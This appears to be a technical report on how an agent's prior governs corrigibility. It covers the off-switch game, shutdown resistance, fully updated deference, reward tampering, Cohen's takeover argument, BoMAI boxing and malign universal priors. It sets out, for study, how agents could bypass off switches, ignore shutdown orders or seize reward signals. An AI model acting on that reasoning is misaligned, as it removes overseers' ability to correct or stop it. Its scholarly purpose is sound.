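Death has value 0, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment then avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, as when designers shift the range to between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome and the agent takes a fatal action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which policy the agent prefers, because it lowers the value of every policy equally, but here it lowers the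 value of staying alive and leaves the value of death unchanged.

Lowering all rewards by the same amount can change the agent's preference even if they stay positive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action safely gives a reward of 1 per step. The other gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards changes these values to 0.40 and 0.47, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action.

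None of this depends on a prior, since the agent knows its environment. Designers can prevent the effect by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts along with all the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, because an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way. It would also fall short of the agent Thornley asks for in *The Shutdown Problem*, which shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

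The reward scale determines how good death is for the agent, but if the agent doesn't know its environment, its prior can override the scale by changing which actions it expects to lead to death. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.80 per step and could take an action that shuts it down. Its prior gives probability δ to an environment in which the operators restart it and give it a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise the shutdown is permanent and worth 0. The agent chooses shutdown once δ exceeds 0.80, even though its rewards are never negative. If every reward is lowered by 1, carrying on is worth −0.20 per step, so death, still worth 0, is better. But if the prior now gives probability δ to an environment that keeps the agent running after a shutdown attempt and gives it a reward of −1 forever, the agent stays alive once δ exceeds 0.20.

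### How survival changes the agent's beliefs

Suppose two environments are identical except that one kills the agent with probability 1% at every step. Each time the agent survives a step, it multiplies its odds of being in the dangerous environment by 0.99. After 459 steps, the odds are about a hundredth of what they were. No observation can raise them again, because only the agent's death would favour the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

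Martin and colleagues prove that this ratio never rises, whatever positive weights the prior gives the two environments. They also prove that, under AIXI's usual prior, the agent's estimated chance of dying on the course of action it actually takes goes to zero, even if the danger is real. They call the result counterintuitive, but the agent is reasoning correctly from its prior. If safe and dangerous environments were equally common, about 99% of the agents still running after 459 steps would be in safe ones. The few survivors in dangerous environments would wrongly be just as confident that they were safe.

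The agent's beliefs about actions it avoids don't change in this way. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never collects evidence on whether jumping is fatal, and the probability it assigns to that stays at its prior value. Similarly, an agent that has never gone near its off switch keeps its prior beliefs about what happens after shutdown.

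### The off-switch game

AIXI treats the person at the switch as just another part of its environment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent has a plan worth U to the human, where U can be negative and doing nothing is worth 0. Only the human knows U. The agent can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise.

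Without asking, the agent can get the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, it gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. The gain from deferring is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This gain is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Taking expectations preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. The proof works for any prior under which U has a finite expectation. If the prior gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, the gain is positive. If the agent is certain whether the plan is good or bad, the gain is 0 and the agent has no reason either to ask or to avoid asking.

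The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, waiting would never be better than both acting and shutting down.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the prior. For a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

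| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Chance that the plan is harmful | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

If asking costs 0.01, perhaps because the human takes time to answer, the first two agents still ask and the last two go ahead without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback among three assumptions that the result needs, along with a rational human and a game played only once. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game.)

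Contamination does little to weaken the agent's incentive to defer. Let B be the expected benefit E[max(U, 0)] and H the expected harm E[max(−U, 0)]. The gain from deferring, Δ, equals the smaller of the two. Moving a share ε of the prior to any contaminant leaves B and H at no less than 1 − ε times their original values, so the gain is still at least (1 − ε)Δ. If asking lowers the agent's utility by c, the agent still asks under any contaminant as long as ε is below 1 − c/Δ. For the first agent in the table, that limit is 97.5%.

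A small contaminant can also restore deference. The third agent starts asking again if it assigns a 0.6% probability to the plan doing harm of size 1.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't hand the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out what the agent should do for any prior and any pattern of human error. They need only the probability that the plan is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each case. By the calculation in their proof, waiting beats acting if the harm the human would prevent exceeds the benefit the human would wrongly block. If the human errs with the same probability η in both cases, this means

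(1 − η)H > ηB.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies the game to Rob, an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, then B is 18, H is 8, and Rob asks as long as Alice errs less than about 31% of the time. If the range is −10 to 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, so Rob stops asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

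If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide, instead of having to defer to her, it would book the hotel whatever she said. With an error rate of 2%, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel even if she refuses, so booking after a refusal has an expected value of about 2.8.

Human error also removes the protection against contamination. Suppose the range is again −40 to 60 and Alice errs 1% of the time, however much is at stake. Rob stops deferring if its prior gives even a 0.08% probability to the booking being worth a million, because the expected loss from a wrong refusal then outweighs the benefit of letting Alice block a bad booking.

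Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a different kind of error, in which the human gets a decision wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)). With β = 10, Alice would wrongly refuse a booking worth 10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 60 only 0.2% of the time. Under this formula, the expected loss from wrong answers is at most about 0.28β, however valuable or harmful the plan is. In the same hotel problem, the gain from deferring is about 6.5, and no contaminant with a share below roughly 70% can eliminate it. This Alice makes many more mistakes over small matters, yet Rob's deference to her is far more robust. That robustness depends mostly on whether people become more reliable as the stakes rise, and Rob's beliefs about this are also part of its prior.

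Neth concludes that if people sometimes give misleading answers, the agent's deference depends on its prior over human preferences, which he presumes is as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. That would undermine the game's appeal, which was that designers who couldn't write down human preferences could leave the agent uncertain about them. Neth adds that an agent may not value information at all if it doesn't maximise expected utility or isn't certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real agent would have reason to doubt that it will update this way.

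*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises the question of whether designers could use knowledge of human preferences to choose priors that favour deferring. Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants would favour deferring, but it can also make the agent less useful to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents that get a noisy reading of U and found that the average benefit to the human was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss from adding uncertainty was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

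### Ignoring a shutdown command

In the off-switch game, an agent that waits is bound by the human's choice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) instead considers an agent that receives instructions as evidence and then decides what to do. The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky path is therefore worth 2 or −50.

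With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky path then looks better than the safe one for both values of θ. Instructions can only give the agent information about θ, so no instruction changes its choice. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

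A shutdown button on the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty agent values shutdown at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe path and then shut down any agent that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails if the agent can find a route around the button.

Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the agent has the right formula but thinks θ = 1 is very unlikely. Once on the risky path, it carries on if its probability for θ = 1 is below 1/26. If it believes that people give the right instruction 99% of the time, a shutdown order multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 99, so the agent obeys only if its prior probability was above about 1 in 2,500. A second, independent order would lower this threshold to about 1 in 245,000. An agent with a prior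 probability of zero will ignore any number of orders, but moving 0.1% of the prior to θ = 1 is enough to make it obey the first.

This fits a finding in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot whose model omits features of human preferences obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. That is a reason to include too many features rather than too few, though Carey doubts that any designer could include everything that might matter. He prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the prior is wrong. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly ranks deference strictly above the agent's task, so that no expected task reward can outweigh it.

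### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with a suitable prior may defer only for a while. The article *updated deference* describes an agent that is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that humans know. At first it has a good reason to let them shut it down. But it would do better to learn the right goal by watching them and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown from the start.

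As an invented example, suppose three goals are equally likely. The agent scores 1 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, so guessing scores 1/3 on average. A compromise between the three goals scores 0.5, and letting humans take over scores 0.7, which makes it the best of these options. If the agent can also stay on and identify the right goal with 90% reliability, it expects to score 0.9 and no longer wants to hand over control.

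In the off-switch game, learning reduces what the agent gains by asking the human before acting. Suppose the agent's prior over U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each observation of U has a standard error of 1. If the observations average 1, asking is worth 0.015 after three observations and 0.007 after four. If asking also reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent stops asking after the fourth observation. Its confidence is not a problem if the observations are sound. But an agent that consistently misreads human behaviour, so that a plan worth −1 looks as if it were worth 1, stops asking just as soon.

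The agent's assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences is like the unrevisable part of a prior, since more observations of the same kind can't correct it. The article argues that designers can't solve this problem by making the agent believe that human behaviour is uninformative, because the agent would then have no reason to defer. It would average over any uncertainty that no evidence can resolve and act as if it had a single fixed goal.

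*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both the agent's calibration and its other sources of information. An agent guaranteed to learn the right goal would hardly need an off switch, so the argument matters when designers can't be sure that their prior will lead the agent to that goal.

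### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

So far the human has known everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human rational and the feedback free. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

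| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human then knows that a request means modern code, and again allows it only on version 2.0. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch when it has legacy code, even though it shares the human's goal and the human makes no mistakes.

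This result depends only partly on the prior. Let v be the probability of version 2.0. If v is below 3/4, the best plan is to run legacy code without asking. Above 3/4, the assistant does better to switch itself off when it has legacy code. Waiting every time is never best for any v strictly between 0 and 1, so the prior determines only whether the assistant bypasses the human's decision by acting or by shutting down.

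Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that never waiting is optimal if the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking if the human can see the whole version number. The extra information improves the average result from 1 to 4/3, because the human and the assistant can now avoid the worst combination without giving up the good ones.

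Taking information away from the assistant can also make it defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent learning human preferences will respond properly to shutdown requests if several conditions hold, including that it knows everything the human has observed. Garber and colleagues' file example violates that condition because only the human can see the version number.

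## Reward tampering and malign hypotheses in the prior

AIXI receives a numerical reward at each step and has to infer what the reward depends on, whereas an agent in the off-switch game has to infer what a human wants. Several hypotheses may fit every reward so far and still lead to different actions. Hypotheses that fit equally well keep the relative weights the prior gave them, so the prior determines what the agent does.

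One possible explanation is that reward comes from the equipment that delivers it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual equipment as an implemented reward function, a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number. An agent that maximises this number may have an incentive to rewrite the program or overwrite its output. In the biological counterpart, a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure centres of rats' brains directly.

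### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of its reward signal. Cohen explains the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

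The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The box hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that reward equals the number on the box. The camera hypothesis, which he calls the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two agree as long as nothing blocks the camera's view of the box. An agent that believes the box hypothesis tries to improve the world, while one that believes the camera hypothesis would rather put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

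The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding the paper up to the camera once. This test always refutes the box hypothesis, because the camera determines what the agent receives. The designers were relying on a false belief, so the agent behaves well only until it runs the test.

After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep the camera's number at 1 for as long as possible. Cohen expects this to require taking over the world, since people who noticed the paper would switch the agent off. Even a secure agent could use more resources to guard against unlikely dangers such as a comet strike. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving them none to grow food.

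### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument has six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information. It doesn't initially consider the box hypothesis far more probable than the camera hypothesis. It gives up little by testing the two hypotheses. At least one plan available to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat weaker opponents, including people trying to stop it, in any winnable contest.

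Only the assumption about initial probabilities restricts the prior, and Cohen says that whether it holds depends on the agent's situation. He expects it to fail for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer that simulates the game and a physical process that someone could tamper with. A test would also be hard to run using only chess moves. An agent that works in the wider world already has to model cameras and computers in detail, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

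A small calculation shows how strongly the prior must favour the box hypothesis to prevent a test. Suppose the agent earns 0.80 per step from its intended task and could earn 1 per step by controlling the signal if the camera hypothesis is true. A test takes one step, earns nothing and settles the matter. Let p be the probability of the camera hypothesis and N the number of later steps, all of which count equally. Testing has an expected gain of 0.20pN and costs 0.80, so it is worthwhile when

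p > 4/N.

Under a universal prior, each extra bit in the description of the camera hypothesis halves its weight.

| Extra bits needed to describe the camera hypothesis | Prior odds against it | Later steps above which a test is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 4,100 |
| 20 | About a million to 1 | 4.2 million |
| 30 | About a billion to 1 | 4.3 billion |

Without a test, the agent would gamble on the camera hypothesis only if p exceeded 0.80. If it can test, a patient agent can act on a much lower probability. Cohen gives the opposite case, in which an agent with billion-to-one odds that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't bother to test.

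The number of extra bits depends on the reference machine, so the assumption about the prior may hold on one machine and fail on another.

If N is 10,000 and the odds against the camera hypothesis are a million to one, the agent doesn't test, but moving 0.04% of its prior to the camera hypothesis is enough to make it test. An agent that starts with even odds still tests unless a contaminant favouring the box hypothesis takes up more than 99.9% of the prior. A contaminant that permanently punishes testing can deter the agent with a much smaller share. With even odds, a patient agent expects 0.90 per step from testing and 0.80 from its task, so giving the punishing environment about 11% of the prior is enough to deter it.

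The agent may also really be punished for testing. If each test carries a 1% risk that people will notice and shut the agent down for good, p has to exceed about 4% no matter how patient the agent is. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find tests that sacrifice little reward, but a test that sacrifices one step of reward doesn't qualify if it also risks all later reward.

One of the interviewers suggested making the camera hypothesis less plausible by covering the box during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to send this message through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody has pressed the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complex than the original but still fits all the data. Cohen doesn't rule out that repeated attempts like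 this could create a strong enough bias against the camera hypothesis, and he would like to see people try.

The interviewers also raised Turner's point that an agent trained on a reward may not pursue it. Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen would describe a trained system that supposedly "just wants to win at chess" as having an enormous bias toward the distal model. He sees the disagreement as being about how strong a bias training creates. His argument doesn't establish how strong that bias is in systems that act in the wider world.

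### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave AIXI-like agents access to a "delusion box", which replaces the agent's percepts according to any rule the agent programs. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would program the box to show the highest possible reward. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations, or to predict its observations correctly, would also use the box, but an agent that seeks knowledge would not, because the box can't show it anything new about the world.

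This model leaves no uncertainty about the source of reward. The agent maximises what it perceives, whether or not the percept has passed through the box, so it tampers once it knows how the box works. The 2022 argument adds an account of how an agent that started with the designers' intended hypothesis would discover its mistake.

The prior still matters in Ring and Orseau's model, because the agent would avoid the delusion box if its prior assigned enough probability to an environment that permanently punishes using it.

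### An agent with no use for the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove the incentive to tamper by changing the agent's surroundings and its horizon. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI acts in episodes of fixed length and maximizes reward only within the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, the episode's rewards are fixed.

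In an ordinary episode, BoMAI finds the most probable environment and follows the best policy for it. In an exploratory episode, a human mentor chooses the actions. BoMAI calls on the mentor with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, capped at 1. If the prior has finite entropy and gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the probability of calling on the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

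Two of the six assumptions in the 2022 argument fail for BoMAI. Its episodes are short, so a test uses up a larger share of each one. It also plans with only one hypothesis, so it places no value on finding out whether another is true.

The design still leaves a rival hypothesis about reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that the operator's rewards are stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might model its reward as whatever the memory cell contains, and predict that it could trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the intended one, that reward is the number the operator typed. Under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI would still have a reason to influence the outside world.

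### The assumption that carries the safety result

Cohen and colleagues therefore choose a prior that penalises memory use. Each environment in BoMAI's prior is a Turing machine with two work tapes. One has unlimited length, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The other has ℓ cells and is the only working memory available during an episode. An environment's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1.

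A machine can model the room on the short tape and update its model of the outside world between episodes. If an episode's rewards depend on how actions in that episode affect the outside world, the machine has to compute those effects during the episode, which should take extra cells. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells reduce an environment's weight by a factor of ten billion.

Cohen and colleagues prove that evidence is unlikely to undo a large enough penalty. If the true environment's prior weight is more than c times the combined prior weight of all environments that need more cells, the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to those environments forever is at most 1/c. Lowering β raises c, so the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using them approaches 1.

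The penalty leads to safety only under the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that an environment needs more cells than the true one if it predicts accurately under BoMAI's own policy but makes reward depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. If the assumption is false, the penalty can favor a memory hypothesis over the true environment. A memory hypothesis that needs one cell fewer gains a factor of 1/β, which is 100 when β = 0.01, and a harsher penalty increases this advantage.

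The assumption is open to some doubt, because a model of the true environment has to describe the room correctly whatever BoMAI does, while a rival has to be accurate only for what BoMAI actually does. A rival could save cells by describing untried actions badly and use them for a crude model of the outside world. In support of the assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks. They present this as a proof of concept, and they studied ordinary programs, not the hypotheses of a universal agent.

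The result also depends on using almost exactly the chosen prior. In a class of environments this large, the true one might have a prior weight of only 10⁻³⁰. Moving 10⁻²⁹ of the prior to an equally accurate memory hypothesis would make that hypothesis about ten times as probable as the true environment, and BoMAI would plan with it from then on unless evidence distinguished the two.

Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before BoMAI settles on a safe hypothesis. They expect BoMAI to learn that its reward stops once the door opens, well before it understands the outside world in any detail. The mentor could teach it this during exploratory episodes.

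### Simulators inside the universal prior

The memory hypothesis is mistaken but involves no deliberate deception. In a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior also contains hypotheses containing beings who try to deceive the agent. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The usual universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that predicts what a person will type could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, or it could simulate the entire universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. The second program takes far more time to run, but its code may be shorter, because the beginning of the universe may be simpler to describe than a room with a person in it. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating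 ours.

Xu uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a procedure for reading one cell. For universes of this kind in general, Xu guesses 10 to 1,000 bytes.

Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe discover that its laws are simple. They can infer that programs simulating their universe have substantial weight in a universal prior, and that some of those programs output whatever happens at particular places in it. By controlling these places, they could influence a civilisation elsewhere that uses the prior to make decisions. They would simulate that civilisation, write out the data it has observed, and continue with accurate predictions until it faced an important decision. Then they would write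 a false prediction that serves their aims.

Until that moment, their program fits the data as well as the true one. Xu argues that the deviation needs no code of its own, because the inhabitants decide on it themselves. This is a reply to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

The argument therefore depends on the lengths of the two programs. The true program has to specify our universe and the location of the camera or keyboard that produces the data. The simulators' program has to specify their universe, a way of reading its output, and which of their many simulations is ours. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reduces the comparison roughly to whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to describe than the location of our planet. Simulators would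 ignore most places in a universe because no one there makes decisions, so their program can omit much of the information needed to specify the location.

Xu also expects simulators to concentrate on civilisations whose reference machine makes the simulators' universe especially simple. Xu guesses that this multiplies the simulators' weight by a million to a billion, and that ignoring unimportant decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together these save about 30 to 40 bits. If the simulators' program would otherwise be 35 bits longer than the true one, which program has more weight depends on where in that range the saving falls. Saving 40 bits gives the simulators' program 32 times the weight of the true one, while saving 30 bits gives it only 1/32 the weight of the true one.

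### Why accurate prediction does not rule them out

A universal predictor's total log loss is limited, but the harm from a single deception is not. If simulators have 32 times the weight of the truth and give the actual outcome probability zero, the predictor loses about 5 bits on that outcome, and the simulators' program is refuted. This loss is well within the limit, but if the prediction was used to decide whether to switch on a dangerous machine, that one error could be disastrous.

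The simulators can also avoid being caught. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter relies on the limit on prediction errors, and another replies that a deceptive predictor could wait any length of time before deceiving the agent. It could also make false predictions only about actions the agent is unlikely to choose. Such a lie doesn't reduce the simulators' weight as long as the agent believes it and avoids the action, which is how the threat in a dogmatic prior survives.

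Wyeth gives a reason why the danger might fade. Moments that simulators can pick out with a short description become rarer over time, so an agent that passes many of them without interference should gradually stop expecting it. But he notes that this happens very slowly, and the expectation of interference might still affect the agent's decisions for many years.

### Objections about machines, channels and computing time

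The claim that universal priors are malign can't hold for all of them. The mixing used to build the dogmatic prior could instead give 99.9% of the weight to the true environment, if that environment is computable, or to simulators. Christiano and Xu make this claim about the machines people would naturally choose without knowing the true environment in advance.

Xu suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using precise historical data that simulators would find hard to reproduce. Simulators could then no longer concentrate on civilisations whose machine favours them. In the example with a 35-bit disadvantage, they would save only about 10 bits, so the truth would have about 33 million times their weight. Xu warns that some simulators might still be able to reconstruct the history or might coordinate with one another.

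Cohen has a different objection, which he and Christiano debate under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argues that the rules that produce a Turing machine's output can be entirely independent of the rules that govern the universe simulated on it. In his example, a machine has 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. The simulated universe's inhabitants would have no evidence about which of the 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible output rules is real. Cohen concludes that reasonable inhabitants wouldn't devote many resources to trying to control the output.

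Christiano replies that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, since very few output rules would happen to read the data from one particular camera on Earth. The simulators can ignore rules they have no way of influencing and prepare many channels at once, for instance by controlling the highest-energy events in their universe, so they don't need to identify the real rule. He adds that if the probability of their making the attempt were only 1%, their weight would fall by just 7 bits. That is a small reduction if the simulators' advantage is large, but a few such reductions would be decisive in a comparison as close as the 35-bit example.

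Simulators with opposing aims might also cancel one another out. Xu doubts this, because a program's prior weight falls so steeply with its length that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred equally powerful groups competed, each could attempt to exert influence with 1% probability and still expect a share of the gains.

A prior that penalises computing time might help more. Xu considers the speed prior, which adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time. A program that runs for 10³⁰ steps would get a penalty of about 100 bits, much more than the saving of 30 to 40 bits. But an exact simulation of our universe would also be extremely slow, and a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that time limits would usually exclude it. The remaining candidates would then be fast approximations, some of which might still be malign. Xu mentions an argument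 by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can run other programs that nobody selected for speed. BoMAI's prior might not help either, because it penalises only memory used during an episode, and a simulated civilisation could do most of its reasoning between episodes.

### Whether the problem is peculiar to the universal prior

Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care strongly about other universes. Still, he takes the argument more seriously than he used to. A universal predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it may treat the fact that its data come from a robot's sensors as unlikely and give too much weight to hypotheses that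 explain it.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the worry about malign hypotheses doesn't require a universal prior. An advanced system about to make a pivotal decision might reason that simulations of its observations take few resources to produce, and conclude that it is probably in one. Whoever runs such simulations could then influence real systems that reason the same way.

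Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar view in a review posted with Xu's essay. She traces the problem to three features that a powerful agent might have under many different priors: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the agent's own actions and observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what simulators would want. She would remove the second. She also thinks Solomonoff induction is the wrong setting for analysing the problem, because a real agent can't simulate the universes it is reasoning about. She prefers infra-Bayesianism, a theory designed for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. It replaces the single prior with sets of distributions.

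## Agents that decide with a set of priors

An agent that holds a set of priors gets one expected value per prior for each action, so it needs a rule for choosing an action based on all of these values. Economists and statisticians studied such rules long before infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, argues that rationality does not require being Bayesian.

The usual motivating example is the Ellsberg paradox, which Watson and Holmes describe with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or blue. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. Drawing a red ball wins $100. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it if the prize is for blue. No single prior justifies both preferences, because preferring the first urn for red implies expecting fewer than 50 red balls in the second, while preferring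 it for blue implies expecting more than 50.

### Choosing when the priors disagree

In 1950 Abraham Wald treated a decision as a game against a hostile opponent who sees the action and then picks the worst state of the world. Watson and Holmes object that this is extremely pessimistic in every situation and ignores the evidence about which states are plausible. Under the maximin rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the opponent may only pick a prior from a stated set. If the set contains one prior, the rule is ordinary expected-value maximisation. In the Ellsberg example, if the set covers every possible mix of colours, a bet on either colour from the second urn has a worst-case expected value of $0, compared with $50 for the first urn.

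For each prior, the minimax regret rule measures how far each action's expected value falls short of the best action's. It picks the action whose largest shortfall across the priors is smallest. Peter Walley and Isaac Levi proposed rules that only discard actions. Walley's rule discards an action if some alternative has a higher expected value under every prior. Levi's discards an action unless it is best under at least one prior.

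Suppose that in the two-option problem, the agent's priors assign probabilities from 0.01 to 0.10 to the trap. The untried option is then worth between 0.765 and 0.8415, while the known option is worth 0.80 under every prior.

| Rule | Known option | Untried option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest value) | 0.80 | 0.765 | Known |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall) | 0.0415 | 0.035 | Untried |
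| Walley or Levi | Best if the trap probability is above 0.059 | Best if it is below 0.059 | Either |

Walley's and Levi's rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a machine will pick one of the two original options at random for a fee of 0.001. Using the machine is not best under any prior, so Levi's rule discards it. But it beats the known option when a trap is unlikely and beats the untried option when a trap is likely, so Walley's rule keeps it. Both rules leave more than one option, so the designers still have to add a default. If the default is to keep the present course unless every prior favours a change, the agent will stay with the known option.

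The rules choose the same action when that action is best under every prior. For example, if no prior gave the trap a probability above 0.05, every rule would choose the untried option. In the off-switch game with a rational human and free feedback, waiting is at least as good as acting or shutting down under every prior, so a maximin agent has no reason to bypass the switch.

### When the contaminant can be any environment

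A maximin agent whose set of priors is an ε-contamination class can become less cautious as that set grows. The following result is original to this report.

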